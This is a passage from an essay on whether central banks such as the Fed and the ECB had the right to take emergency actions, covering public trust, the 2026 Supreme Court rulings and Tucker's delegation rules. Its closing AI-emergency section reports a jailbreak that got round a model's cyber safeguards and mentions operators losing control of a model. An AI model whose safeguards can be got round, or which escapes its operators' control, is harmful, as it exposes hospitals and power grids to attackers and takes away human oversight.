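Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, has asked people since 1999 whether they tend to trust the ECB. Shortly before the crisis, about half of EU citizens said they did, and far fewer said they did not. By 2013 and 2014, only about a third trusted it, and distrust was more common than trust. Trust fell most steeply in countries with deep slumps, such as Spain and Greece, but many Germans lost trust too.

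Trust in the ECB was near its lowest a year or more after Draghi's London speech, when the panic in bond markets had ended. This weakens the claim that results bring acceptance. The most likely explanation is that most people judge the economy by jobs, not bond yields. Unemployment reached about 12 percent in the euro area in 2013, and was above 25 percent in Spain and Greece. Few voters could tell whether OMT had prevented something worse.

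In *Explaining European Union Citizens' Trust in the European Central Bank in Normal and Crisis Times* (2013), Ehrmann, Soudan and Stracca used individual Eurobarometer answers to try to separate these influences. They attributed much of the early fall in trust to the worsening economy, a general loss of trust in European institutions, and the troubles of the banks, with which people associated the ECB. The paper first appeared in 2010, so it covers the aftermath of Lehman's failure but not the reaction to OMT. *Crisis and Citizens' Trust in the European Central Bank* (Roth, Gros and Nowak-Lehmann, 2014) followed euro countries up to 2012 and linked the loss of trust to rising unemployment.

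It is hard to isolate how much the ECB's own actions reduced trust in it. Suppose trust in the ECB falls by 15 percentage points in a country while trust in the European Parliament falls by 10. A researcher might conclude that only 5 points are specific to the ECB. But if people turned against the EU partly because the ECB had pressed their government to cut spending, the ECB also caused some of the other 10 points, and this method misses that. The studies support the claim that the slump caused most of the fall in trust, but they are much weaker evidence that people had no objection to what the ECB did.

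Support for the currency has held up far better. In November 2025 the ECB reported that a record 83 percent of people in the euro area supported the euro, and that differences between countries had narrowed significantly. This is probably the best survey evidence that the public values what Draghi promised to preserve. It does not show whether people approve of how he did it, and most have probably never heard of OMT.

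Trust in the EU as a whole has also recovered. It stood at 52 percent in spring 2025, the highest since 2007, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026) put it at 51 percent a year later, with large differences between countries:

| Percent who tend to trust, spring 2026 | The EU | Their national government |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 79 | 54 |
| Ireland | 60 | 48 |
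| Italy | 52 | 37 |
| Germany | 51 | 41 |
| Spain | 47 | 34 |
| Greece | 36 | 21 |

Portugal, Ireland and Greece all had full rescue programs with the ECB closely involved, yet trust in the EU is more than twice as high in Portugal as in Greece. Greece had by far the deepest slump and came closest to leaving the euro. This pattern fits the idea that results affect trust when people experience them directly.

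In all six countries, more people trust the EU than their own elected government. Defenders of the ECB might cite this against critics who say that only elected bodies have a rightful claim to power, although voters can't remove the ECB's Governing Council as they can a government they distrust. The survey also asked people who distrust the EU to give up to three reasons. Only 20 percent cited undemocratic decisions, while 41 percent said the EU was too distant from citizens' concerns. In Greece, 41 percent of those who distrust the EU said it did not treat member states fairly, compared with 16 percent in Germany.

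The ECB's reputation suffered again when inflation surged after 2021, this time over price stability, the job the treaties had plainly given it. In February 2024, economists at the German bank Commerzbank thought the ECB was still in a crisis of trust because households did not expect inflation to return to the 2 percent target (FXStreet's *Citizens’ trust in the ECB still in tatters* (2024)).

### Confidence in the Fed

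The polling company Gallup has asked Americans every year since 2001 how much confidence they have in the Fed's chair to do the right thing for the economy. Alan Greenspan had the confidence of 74 percent in 2001. Ben Bernanke had about half in 2009 and about four in ten by 2012, even though the Fed's emergency loans had made money by then. In July 2009 Gallup also asked people to rate nine federal agencies. The Fed came last, behind the tax authority, with 30 percent calling its work excellent or good.

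In the spring of 2020, by contrast, the Fed opened emergency programs at least as bold as those of 2008, and confidence in Jerome Powell, then its chair, rose to 58 percent. Congress had voted money for the programs, which may have helped. But the crisis also began with a virus rather than bankers' bad loans, and people often rally behind their leaders early in a crisis, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the vote.

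Inflation then undid the gain. In May 2023, *Gallup* reported that between 34 and 38 percent of adults had confidence in each of Powell, President Biden, Treasury Secretary Yellen and the leaders of Congress (Jones, 2023), the first time all of them had fallen below 40 percent (The Washington Times' *Gallup*, 2023). By December 2025, after months of attacks from President Trump, Powell had the highest approval of 13 public figures in another Gallup poll, at 44 percent (Newser's *The Public Figure With Highest Approval May Be a Surprise*, 2025). Approval and confidence are different measures, and much of the change may reflect what people thought of Trump.

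Confidence in the Fed's chairs seems to follow prices, jobs and party loyalty much more closely than it follows the outcome of emergency loans. This weakens the simple prediction that a successful rescue earns acceptance. It doesn't show that results are irrelevant, because low inflation and full employment are results too.

### The backlash against bailouts

The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, began to spread in February 2009 after a television commentator attacked a government plan to help people behind on their mortgages. Occupy Wall Street, a left-wing movement, began camping in a New York park in September 2011. Its members chanted that the banks "got bailed out" and "we got sold out". Both movements did not distinguish between the capital the Treasury put into banks with Congress's approval and the loans the Fed made without it. Congress's approval evidently did little to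 protect the Treasury's program from public anger.

In Washington, much of this anger went into proposals to "audit the Fed". Outside accountants already checked the Fed's books, and in 2010 Congress had ordered a one-time audit of its emergency loans. The new bills would also have repealed a 1978 restriction that barred Congress's auditors from reviewing monetary policy. The House passed Ron Paul's version by 327 votes to 98 on July 25, 2012, and passed a similar bill in 2014. In January 2016 the Senate voted 53 to 44 in favor of taking up a bill by Rand Paul, Ron Paul's son, but the motion needed 60 votes and failed.

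Supporters of the audit bills argued that an institution able to create and lend trillions should have no secrets from elected representatives. Bernanke replied that members of Congress who disliked an interest-rate decision could send in auditors to second-guess it, which he called a "nightmare scenario". His objection is persuasive about interest rates but is a weak argument against fuller audits of emergency lending. The bills' sponsors weakened their case by treating the two as one subject, but the Fed had made that easy by citing its independence in monetary policy when it refused to name the firms it was lending to.

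In Germany, a group that included several economists founded Alternative for Germany (AfD) in early 2013 to oppose the euro rescues, within months of the OMT announcement. The party won 4.7 percent of the vote that September, just short of the 5 percent needed to enter the Bundestag. It later grew mainly by opposing immigration, so its rise cannot be attributed to the ECB alone. In 2016 Wolfgang Schäuble, the finance minister, nevertheless blamed Draghi's policies for about half of the party's recent success. By then he was complaining more about low interest rates, which hurt German savers, than about the 2012 pledge.

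### Bessent's charge

Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, turned such complaints into an argument about independence. His essay *The Fed's New "Gain-of-Function" Monetary Policy* (2025) compares the Fed's tools since 2008 to laboratory experiments that give a virus new abilities. He argues that the Fed used quantitative easing for years without understanding its effects, and that the policy favored people who already owned shares and houses by raising their prices. He also argues that buying mortgage securities involved the Fed in decisions about who gets credit, which belong to elected officials. Bessent believes an agency that makes political choices will lose the public support its independence depends on. He wanted an independent review of the whole institution, and large purchases only in true emergencies and in coordination with the rest of the government.

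The research on quantitative easing lends support to Bessent's complaint about mortgages. He also accepted that the Fed might need to act in an emergency. His main complaint was that it kept its emergency tools long after the emergency had ended.

Bessent's argument is weakest where it moves from unpopular policies to lost independence. The greatest threat to the Fed's independence in 2025 came from the administration in which he served. Less than two weeks before a shorter version of the essay appeared in the Wall Street Journal, Trump had announced Lisa Cook's dismissal. Trump objected that interest rates were too high, a complaint unlikely to come from someone worried about the harm done by easy money. Bessent's remedy would also make the Fed less independent while it coordinated its purchases with the Treasury. He could answer that such purchases are partly fiscal, so elected officials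 should share responsibility for them. That is reasonable, but it supports reducing the Fed's independence in emergencies rather than protecting it.

### The Supreme Court's exception

In June 2026 the Supreme Court had to decide the legal basis for the Fed's independence. Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. His letters alleged no misconduct and described their service as "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, six of nine justices held that he could dismiss them. The commission writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. The majority considered this executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. The ruling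 overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected the heads of independent agencies from such dismissals. The dissenters warned that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission were among the agencies now exposed.

*Trump v. Cook*, decided five to four the same day, made the Fed an exception. The government argued that "cause" for removal included any concern about a governor's conduct or competence, while Cook's lawyers argued that it covered only inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The majority rejected both definitions but did not fully define the term itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that whether misconduct counts as cause will depend partly on how serious it was and how closely it relates to a governor's duties.

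Chief Justice Roberts based the Fed's exception on the statute and the history of the early national banks. He wrote that "any change in that scheme must come from Congress, not the courts" (Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*). This is a claim of input legitimacy, that the governors keep their protection because an elected Congress gave it to them.

Consequences played some part in the ruling. Roberts cited past panics, and the majority settled the constitutional question, which the government had not raised, partly to avoid doubt about such an important institution. But these are reasons to have an independent central bank at all. The ruling does not depend on whether the Fed performed well in 2008, so a Fed with a record of failures would have the same protection.

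The exception may not be very secure. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who was in the majority in both, stressed that the Court had not decided whether Trump could lawfully remove Cook. Axios' *The Fed's independence is still on the line* raises the possibility that a president could find a trivial pretext, have loyal officials conduct a hearing and still remove a governor. But the majority said the issue was whether the stated cause showed unfitness or the president was seeking a "more congenial" replacement, which gives judges some basis for rejecting a pretext.

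### Where emergency lending stands

Neither the Congressional Research Service nor DLA Piper discusses emergency lending in its analysis of the rulings. Jones Day comes closer, saying that both concurring and dissenting justices raised the open question about the Fed's executive power. The justices only hinted at emergency lending, in the majority's footnote on new regulatory powers and in Justice Thomas's point that the early national banks had not rescued other banks.

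Those hints matter because the exception rests on history. A judge looking for early American precedents will find it much easier to defend setting the value of money than lending $85 billion to an insurer in return for most of its shares. The Fed could argue that stopping panics is inseparable from keeping the currency sound, and that the early banks also lent in times of trouble. If judges rejected that argument, they might leave monetary policy protected but make the Fed answer to the president for emergency lending. Congress has already moved partway there by requiring the Treasury secretary to approve such lending. Under the Court's reasoning, the actions that defenders cite as the Fed's greatest successes therefore have less protection than its routine decisions on interest rates.

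### The second attempt to remove Cook

Trump responded to the ruling by promising to "take appropriate action immediately". On October 9, 2026, he set up a committee of administration officials to examine Cook's mortgage statements. His memo said she "shall" attend a White House hearing on November 5 (PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026)). In early November, both sides asked the judge to pause Cook's lawsuit during the inquiry (Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026)).

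The administration later moved the hearing to December 14. On November 17 Cook's lawyers said she would not take part, calling the process unfair and its outcome predetermined, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). One lawyer said she had "no legal obligation" to appear (CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*). Because the Supreme Court required only notice and a chance to respond, possibly in writing, the government can now argue that she had that chance and turned it down.

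This dispute is about interest rates and has little to do with rescues. Cook called the mortgage allegations a "manufactured pretext" for removing her because she would not give in to political pressure over rates. Trump denies that, but he has repeatedly demanded rate cuts. In September 2026 the Fed raised rates instead, and he blamed "a very hostile board", according to Raw Story's *Trump forces hand-picked Fed chief into brawl* (2026). Presidents also pressured the Fed long before 2008, as Nixon did with Arthur Burns. The crisis actions may have reduced the Fed's support in Congress, but they cannot explain why a president wants lower rates.

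The rise in rates is also some evidence that a president doesn't always control the people he appoints. Trump chose Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair since 2026, and Warsh's Fed still defied him. Kathryn Judge, whose proposal for emergency guarantees would give the Treasury secretary more power, warned that people could read silence from Warsh about Cook as complicity in weakening the Fed's protection.

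Warsh was one of the four governors who approved the emergency loan to Bear Stearns in March 2008. In July 2026, at his first appearance before Congress as chair, he criticized past bailouts but did not rule out intervening again (Williams 2026, *Warsh doesn't want more bailouts, but won't commit to no bailouts*). He also worried about stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, which holders could rush to cash in, as in a bank run. His reluctance to promise is understandable, because a firm promise of rescue would encourage risk-taking and few investors would believe a firm promise never to rescue anyone.

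Pressure over interest rates could still affect emergency lending, because the Board votes on it. The Treasury secretary's veto lets a president block a loan but not order one. If a president could replace governors after little more than a formal hearing, the new majority might provide the five votes needed to approve a program the old Board would have refused, including one that favored the president's allies.

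## Whether good results can give a right to act

The argument that the Fed and the ECB had the right to act because their actions worked has five premises:

1. A grave harm was close.
2. Elected bodies could not act in time.
3. The central bank could.
4. It acted for ends that nearly everyone shared.
5. It succeeded.

The conclusion is that the central bank had the right to act. The first four premises concern the situation officials faced when they decided, and only the fifth concerns results. Someone who accepts the first four may already think the officials were entitled to act, just as a neighbor is entitled to break down a door to put out a fire. The fifth premise matters only if success adds to that case.

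### How near the harm was

In 2008 the danger was plainly close. Bear Stearns expected to file for bankruptcy within a day, and AIG could not meet its trading partners' demands for collateral. It is harder to judge how close the danger was in the euro crisis. Spain could have borrowed at 7 percent for some time before becoming insolvent. The ECB had more reason to fear that investors would stop lending to Spain at any price, which could have happened within weeks. That was a reasonable forecast, but nobody could be sure of it.

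In both cases, the officials who declared the emergency gained power from it. The Fed's governors decide whether circumstances are "unusual and exigent", and the ECB justified OMT by its own diagnosis of blocked monetary transmission. In *Emergency Europe*, the political scientist Jonathan White warns that European leaders increasingly treat representative democracy as a norm they can waive in emergencies, so that decisions with lasting effects escape public debate. His book *Politics of last resort* traces this habit to the weakness of Europe's executives, who have lost much of their connection with voters. Posner and Vermeule see nearly the opposite effect in the Bush administration, which they think went to Congress for permission because it was weak. This may be because Bush had one legislature to ask, while power in Europe is spread much more widely.

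In *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), a debate among seven scholars, White and Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argue that emergency measures always involve a choice about what to protect first and never follow from necessity alone. In 2012, the ECB had to weigh the danger of a euro breakup against the risk to taxpayers in the stronger countries. The danger may still have been real, and White and Kreuder-Sonnen accept that some crises would drive even well-meaning officials to emergency measures. But while a grave threat justifies doing something about it, officials still have to defend the particular measure they choose.

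A right that comes from an emergency should end when the emergency does. The Fed's 2008 programs mostly met this test, since they shrank quickly once markets recovered. The ECB's record is more mixed, as de Boer and van 't Klooster (2020) show in *The ECB, the courts and the issue of democratic legitimacy after Weiss*. In March 2020 the ECB announced €750 billion of pandemic bond purchases, and in June it raised the total to €1.35 trillion. Unlike OMT, these purchases did not require a state to accept a rescue program first. The ECB also described the limits on its earlier purchases as "self-imposed", which meant it could revise them. The pandemic was a new emergency and may well have justified a bolder response, but the ECB had dropped some of the restraints that made its earlier programs easier to defend.

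### Whether elected bodies could have acted

No legislature could have voted in time to save Bear Stearns in March 2008 or AIG in September. Congress took 14 days to pass the $700 billion rescue, which was quick. It has moved faster, authorizing military force within a week of the September 11, 2001, attacks, but even a week would have been too long for either firm.

The second premise is much weaker for the rest of 2008. Six months passed between the rescue of Bear Stearns and the failure of Lehman Brothers. In July Congress passed a law to deal with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies, so it was able to legislate on the crisis. Officials could have asked it then for clear authority to rescue an investment bank. They had a reason to hesitate, because the request might have alarmed investors and started a run. If they held back for that reason, they chose to wait even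 though they had time to ask. The Fed also announced its purchases of commercial paper three weeks after the run on money market funds began. Congress had spent most of those weeks debating a financial rescue, and could have added a clause on commercial paper.

Posner and Vermeule argue in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* that legislators and judges in a serious crisis know too little, and face too much public pressure for quick action, to do anything except hand the executive broad powers and hope for the best. They name this view after Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who thought that no law could govern a true emergency. The breadth of the 2008 rescue act fits their description, but the House's initial rejection of the bill fits it less well. They also acknowledge that after September 11 the Bush administration got most, but not all, of what it asked for.

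Even if Posner and Vermeule are right about why legislatures give way, their theory does not show that officials may act without asking them. It also concerns power passing to an elected president. Tucker (2016), in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?*, answers this line of thinking with an argument from the political theorist Nomi Lazar. She holds that emergency powers do not abolish democratic accountability as long as the executive who uses them faces future elections, which central bankers do not.

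The ECB's defenders can fairly say that changing the treaties would have taken far too long, but the six weeks between Draghi's London speech and the approval of OMT were long enough for parliaments to debate the plan. The greater obstacle was that some might have rejected it. In the same debate as White, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi cites a survey from early 2012 in which 61 percent of Germans opposed bailout payments to indebted EU countries and 28 percent supported them. He argues that Germany's leaders followed such views closely. When the American and French presidents pressed Merkel in 2011 to support Italy without the guarantees she wanted, she replied that she was "not going to commit suicide", meaning at the polls.

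Having no time to ask an elected body is a very different defense from expecting it to refuse. Officials who lack time can at least suppose that it would have agreed, but those who expect a refusal are overruling it. The ECB could answer that Germans were a minority of the euro area's population, and that no parliament had the power to decide for the whole of it. This is a reasonable complaint about how governments designed the euro, but nobody asked the wider population either.

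The third premise, that the central bank could act, is mostly true. The Fed could lend within hours, though it could not supply capital. The ECB could promise to buy bonds, although governments first had to approve a rescue program. But being able to act does not by itself give anyone the right to. In 1907 the banker J. P. Morgan could stop a panic, and he bullied other financiers into a joint rescue. The political scientist Philip Wallach recounts in *Law, Legitimacy, and Crisis Government* that the public distrusted Morgan anyway, and that congressional hearings raised the suspicion that Wall Street had engineered the panic for its own gain.

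### Whether the ends were shared

The main difficulty with the fourth premise is that people disagreed about who should bear the risk of stopping the panics, even though nearly everyone wanted them to stop.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone is a leading defender of unelected expert bodies in the EU. Högenauer and Howarth (2019), in *The democratic deficit and European Central Bank crisis monetary policies*, summarize his conditions. An institution like the ECB is legitimate if it has a specified mandate, well-defined procedures, enough expertise and a willingness to protect interests that are widely spread among the public. It must also justify its decisions and produce sound results, so results are only one of several conditions. Scharpf similarly thinks that good performance cannot fully make up for a lack of consent. Neither view does much to justify officials who exceeded their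 mandate and can point only to success.

Majone's defense works best when an institution's decisions redistribute little, but Högenauer and Howarth argue that the ECB's crisis policies redistributed substantially. Before OMT, the ECB bought about €220 billion of bonds from five troubled states, which lowered those governments' borrowing costs. Högenauer and Howarth regard OMT as a large extension of the ECB's potential fiscal power, which the ECB gave itself without much consultation. They add that OMT strained the mandate less than the earlier purchases did because it came with conditions.

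Tucker argues that a policy may have distributional effects that legislators broadly foresaw, but that unelected officials should not make big choices about winners and losers, because the losers have no representative in the decision. This is more workable than ruling out all redistribution, which would stop a central bank from lending in a panic or even raising interest rates, since higher rates help savers and hurt borrowers. Lending to all the main securities dealers on the same terms passes Tucker's test, but rescuing Bear Stearns and AIG and not Lehman fails it. OMT is a less clear case, but its promise to share losses equally with private bondholders arguably fails too, because it settled in advance who would pay if a state defaulted.

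Högenauer and Howarth also count low public attention among the traditional supports of the ECB's legitimacy. This may help to explain why the bank had an easier time before the crisis, but it is a poor test of whether the bank had a right to act, because a policy does not become more rightful when fewer people notice it.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a good result. In 2012 one person might have judged the ECB by whether every country stayed in the euro, and another by whether German taxpayers escaped new risks. De Boer and van 't Klooster argue that democratic procedures matter because of this kind of disagreement. People who disagree about the best outcome may still agree on a fair way to choose one.

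### Why success comes too late

When Weidmann voted against OMT on September 6, 2012, nobody knew whether the program would work. If the ECB's right to act depended on success, Draghi could not have told him then whether the bank had that right. The question of who has authority matters most when someone objects to a decision, and at that point there are no results to consult.

Judging by results also makes the right to act depend on luck. Suppose a rescue has an 80 percent chance of success. If it works, the public gains $500 billion compared with doing nothing. If it fails, the public loses $1 trillion. The average result is a gain of $200 billion (80 percent of $500 billion, minus 20 percent of $1 trillion), so a prudent official would go ahead. If officials in two countries both attempt such a rescue on the same evidence, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 32 percent chance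 that exactly one succeeds. Under a rule based on results, one official would then have had the right to act and the other would have abused power, although they made the same decision.

The same rule is too kind to reckless officials. Suppose another rescue is just as likely to succeed but would cost $5 trillion if it failed:

| | Prudent rescue | Reckless rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 80% |
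| Gain if it succeeds | $0.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| Loss if it fails | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Average result | +$0.2 trillion | -$0.6 trillion |
| How often an outcome rule approves | 80% of the time | 80% of the time |
| How often a rule based on the evidence at the time approves | Always | Never |

An institution that took the reckless gamble in three crises would still have a 51 percent chance of succeeding in all three and giving its defenders a perfect record to cite.

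When to stop counting results is also unclear. The rescue of Bear Stearns looked like a success in the spring of 2008. In a comment on Tucker's paper, the economist John Cochrane argues that the rescue led investors to believe the government would not let an investment bank fail, and that Lehman then turned down offers of capital. If he is right, part of the September panic was a result of the March rescue. If results alone decide whether the Fed had the right to save Bear Stearns, it might have had that right until September and then lost it retroactively.

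Tucker's (2020) more general objection, in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, is that every area of policy occasionally fails badly, and that legitimacy keeps people loyal to an institution when that happens. He thinks relying only on continuous success would be "foolhardy". A central bank whose authority came from its results would lose that authority after a failed rescue, when it might need the public's cooperation most.

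### Whether public acceptance can supply the right

Defenders could instead let the public decide afterwards. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought rulers needed a power, called prerogative, to act outside the law for the public good. He wrote that if the people disputed a use of it, its "tendency" to do them good or harm would easily settle the question. Timothy Geithner, who led the New York Fed during the 2008 rescues, held the related view that public belief in a policy's legitimacy depends most on whether the policy works.

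Philip Wallach finds Geithner's view too simple, though often right. He studies legitimacy in the sense of what people actually accept, and identifies four things that contribute to it: legality, democratic support, trust in leaders and accountability afterwards. None of them is essential. When the Treasury guaranteed money market funds in 2008, it relied on what he considers a fairly far-fetched reading of an old statute, and almost nobody complained. In March 2009 the government concluded that the law required it to let AIG pay bonuses to its employees, and that decision provoked the fiercest public anger of the whole crisis.

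Wallach also argues that officials who ignore legitimacy may be unable to carry out their policies, because governments tend to apply unpopular measures half-heartedly or reverse them quickly. On this view, the need for public acceptance can limit officials even where the law does not. This is good practical advice, but public acceptance does not give officials permission to act. Wallach observes that the typical politically engaged citizen has never heard of Maiden Lane. The Fed's purchases of commercial paper drew little protest, which may mean that people approved of them or that they did not know about them.

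### Judging officials by what they knew

Locke's word "tendency" suggests a better rule, because officials can estimate what an action tends to do before they take it. A court, legislature or auditor could ask whether careful officials with the same evidence would have expected the action to do more good than harm, and whether a more clearly authorized measure would have worked. Both prudent officials in the example would be judged the same way, and the reckless one would fail the test even if the rescue succeeded.

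Results still count as evidence under this rule, although an observer usually learns less from success than from failure. Wallach admits that in 2008 he suspected the government's loans were disguised spending, and that he worried much less once borrowers repaid them. Suppose borrowers repay 95 percent of careful loans and 80 percent of careless ones, and an observer initially thinks a loan is equally likely to be either. Repayment should raise the observer's confidence that the loan was careful from 50 percent to only 54 percent, while a default should lower it to 20 percent. Wallach was right to worry less, but a single repayment justifies only a small change of mind. Many repayments would justify a larger one if the loans' risks were independent, but in 2008 they all depended on whether the same financial system survived.

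Outsiders can apply the rule only if they have a record of what officials believed at the time. Tucker wants central banks to explain publicly, before any crisis, how they will judge a borrower's solvency and value its collateral, so that outsiders can later check particular decisions. He expects mistakes, because these judgments are forecasts, but over the long run errors in each direction should be about equally common. A central bank that nearly always overvalued collateral would therefore reveal a bias. By this standard, the record of 2008 and 2012 is incomplete. Ball found no such record for Lehman's collateral, and Draghi put no figure on the fear of a breakup.

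Even a perfect record would show only that officials were prudent. A retired central banker with the same evidence might have reached the same conclusion about AIG, but would have had no right to lend it $85 billion of the Fed's money. The officials who made the loan held offices that Congress had created and empowered.

### How far the original delegation reached

The defenders' best reply is that legislators and treaty negotiators could not foresee every danger, so they gave central banks broad powers. On this view, the officials of 2008 and 2012 already had authority to act, whether or not their actions succeeded.

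For the Fed, this explains a good deal. Section 13(3) covers the two programs for dealers, which would have been just as lawful if they had lost money. It also covers a loan to AIG if the collateral was good enough. The same reasoning does much less to justify actions with a weaker legal basis, such as the purchases of commercial paper. Tucker also points out that the Fed has no overall legal objective to preserve financial stability, so Congress had given it an emergency power without a clear purpose.

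The ECB's statute is broader than its critics sometimes suggest, and it covers the tools that OMT would have used. It lets the bank trade marketable instruments of any kind and, by a two-thirds vote, use other methods of monetary control "as it sees fit". De Boer and van 't Klooster report that the central bankers who drafted it in 1990 wanted the ECB to be able to respond to changing markets. The Bundesbank's law was much narrower and listed the permitted assets and maturities in detail.

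The treaty doesn't settle whether the ECB should intervene in a government bond panic, because its drafters assumed that budget rules and the ban on bailouts would prevent one. De Boer and van 't Klooster treat this as a clear case of an authorization gap. The ECB could make a good case for intervening, but it could also have justified doing nothing by reading its task more narrowly, even if inaction bankrupted a member state. They argue that courts cannot fill the gap, because judges are as unelected as central bankers.

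A defender could answer that the drafters used broad wording so that the ECB would make such choices itself. This is convincing for technical matters, such as which collateral to accept. It is harder to believe that governments meant, without saying so, to let the ECB decide whether Spain would go bankrupt.

### Who should decide at the edge of a mandate

Because no legislature can write a complete set of instructions, Tucker concentrates on what should happen when a central bank reaches the limits of its powers but could still do more. He would let legislators delegate a task to an independent agency only if society has settled preferences about it, the goal is reasonably clear, delegation makes the government's commitment more believable and the agency will not have to make major distributional choices. He adds five rules for designing the delegation:

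- Legislators should set the agency's purposes, goals and powers clearly.
- They should also set most of its decision-making procedures.
- The agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion.
- It should be open enough for outsiders to judge both how it uses its powers and how well politicians designed them.
- Everyone should know in advance what will happen, if anything, when the agency reaches its limits in a crisis.

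According to a review in The American Interest, the conditions for delegation in Tucker's later book are demanding and perhaps rarely met. The fifth design rule matters most for 2008 and 2012. Tucker thinks most countries had put almost no effort into deciding whether elected leaders could extend a central bank's powers during a crisis.

Tucker thinks elected politicians must decide whether the central bank may go further, because voters can hold them responsible. In Britain, the Bank of England needs permission from the chancellor, the finance minister, to lend outside its published framework. It also obtained a government guarantee against losses on its quantitative easing. Tucker, who was at the Bank, says its policymakers still decided how much to buy, so they kept their independence despite the guarantee. He finds the American arrangement odder, because the Treasury secretary, who must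 approve the Fed's emergency lending, is no more elected than the Fed's governors. He thinks the democratic approval comes from the secretary's duty to consult the president.

The euro area had no elected executive who could have given such approval in 2012. The American Interest quotes Tucker as calling the ECB's officials "existential guarantors" of the currency, a role they acquired because the EU had no common fiscal authority. Kreuder-Sonnen has suggested an emergency constitution for the EU, which would set rules in advance for activating and using exceptional powers. Markus Patberg, another participant in the debate with White, doubts that the EU court would enforce it during a crisis, given how far the court deferred to the ECB over OMT.

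Tucker also considers what should happen if elected politicians fail to do their part. A legislature might be too paralyzed to act or delegate while a crisis threatens the stability of society. Its members might oppose a rescue in public while signaling in private that they want it. They might retaliate afterwards by cutting the central bank's powers, leaving it weaker in the next crisis. Tucker calls the case for the central bank acting anyway the "Hamiltonian objection", after Alexander Hamilton, and rejects it. In his view, the elected executive must still make the choice, just as the big decisions about war do not belong to generals.

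Tucker then considers a harder version of the example, in which the president's open approval would be counterproductive and doing nothing might lead to civil conflict that endangered democracy itself. He can find no clear duty here, and does not think a cost-benefit calculation would be enough either. He falls back on the hope that central bankers will be virtuous, calls this precarious and concedes, "We seem to be stuck." He advises making such situations as rare as possible by agreeing on procedures beforehand.

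The ECB may have been close to this position in 2012. Merkel supported Draghi's pledge in general terms, but a formal request for approval could have led to a Bundestag vote that she might have lost, or to a delay that investors would not have tolerated. Acting might be the correct choice for officials in that position even if they have no right to make it. They could reasonably ask for forgiveness afterwards, as ministers did for the Bank of England's directors in 1857. Legislators will forgive more easily if the rescue worked. But if they forgive because the officials acted carefully and had nobody to ask in time, they should be just as willing to forgive officials whose equally careful rescue failed.

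## What the cases suggest about acting in an AI emergency

An AI emergency occurs when AI threatens severe harm sooner than ordinary lawmaking can respond. For example, a model might help attackers break into hospitals and power grids, or its operators might lose control of it. The Fed and the ECB faced their crises with statutes, voting boards and long experience with banks. American officials and AI companies had much less to guide them when they made their first decisions of this kind in 2026.

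### Who could act, and under what law

Congress had written no AI equivalent of Section 13(3) when the first serious test came in June 2026. President Trump had issued an executive order that month on testing the most advanced models before release, but participation was voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). States had begun to regulate on their own. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) lists measures in California, New York and Illinois and urges the federal government to build a national framework on them.

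Several governments also run AI safety institutes, which test models for dangerous abilities. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is in the Commerce Department. These institutes know more about the newest models than most officials do, but their access depends largely on agreements with the companies. An institute that found a danger would have to persuade someone else to act on it.

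AI companies have the most immediate power because their models usually run on servers they control, so they can switch a model off within hours. They lose that power if they publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy and nobody can recall it.

### The order that switched off two models

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

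Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable is the same underlying model with safeguards meant to keep users away from those abilities. Officials acted after another company showed them a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that access had to stay closed until the government strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

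Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If that was right, withdrawing Fable alone achieved little. Outsiders could not check either account, because the government had not published the letter or its evidence. The Cato Institute considered the shortage of known facts itself troubling for the rule of law.

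Lutnick relied on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export, and according to the legal website Just Security, the department has done so fairly regularly for sales of computer chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal framework plausible on its face, but adds that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

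Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay written after Bloomberg published the letter, is more doubtful. One regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered every foreign national. Someone who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or code, and the department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions. But the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country excludes finished software, even though a skilled engineer can take that apart and copy it too.

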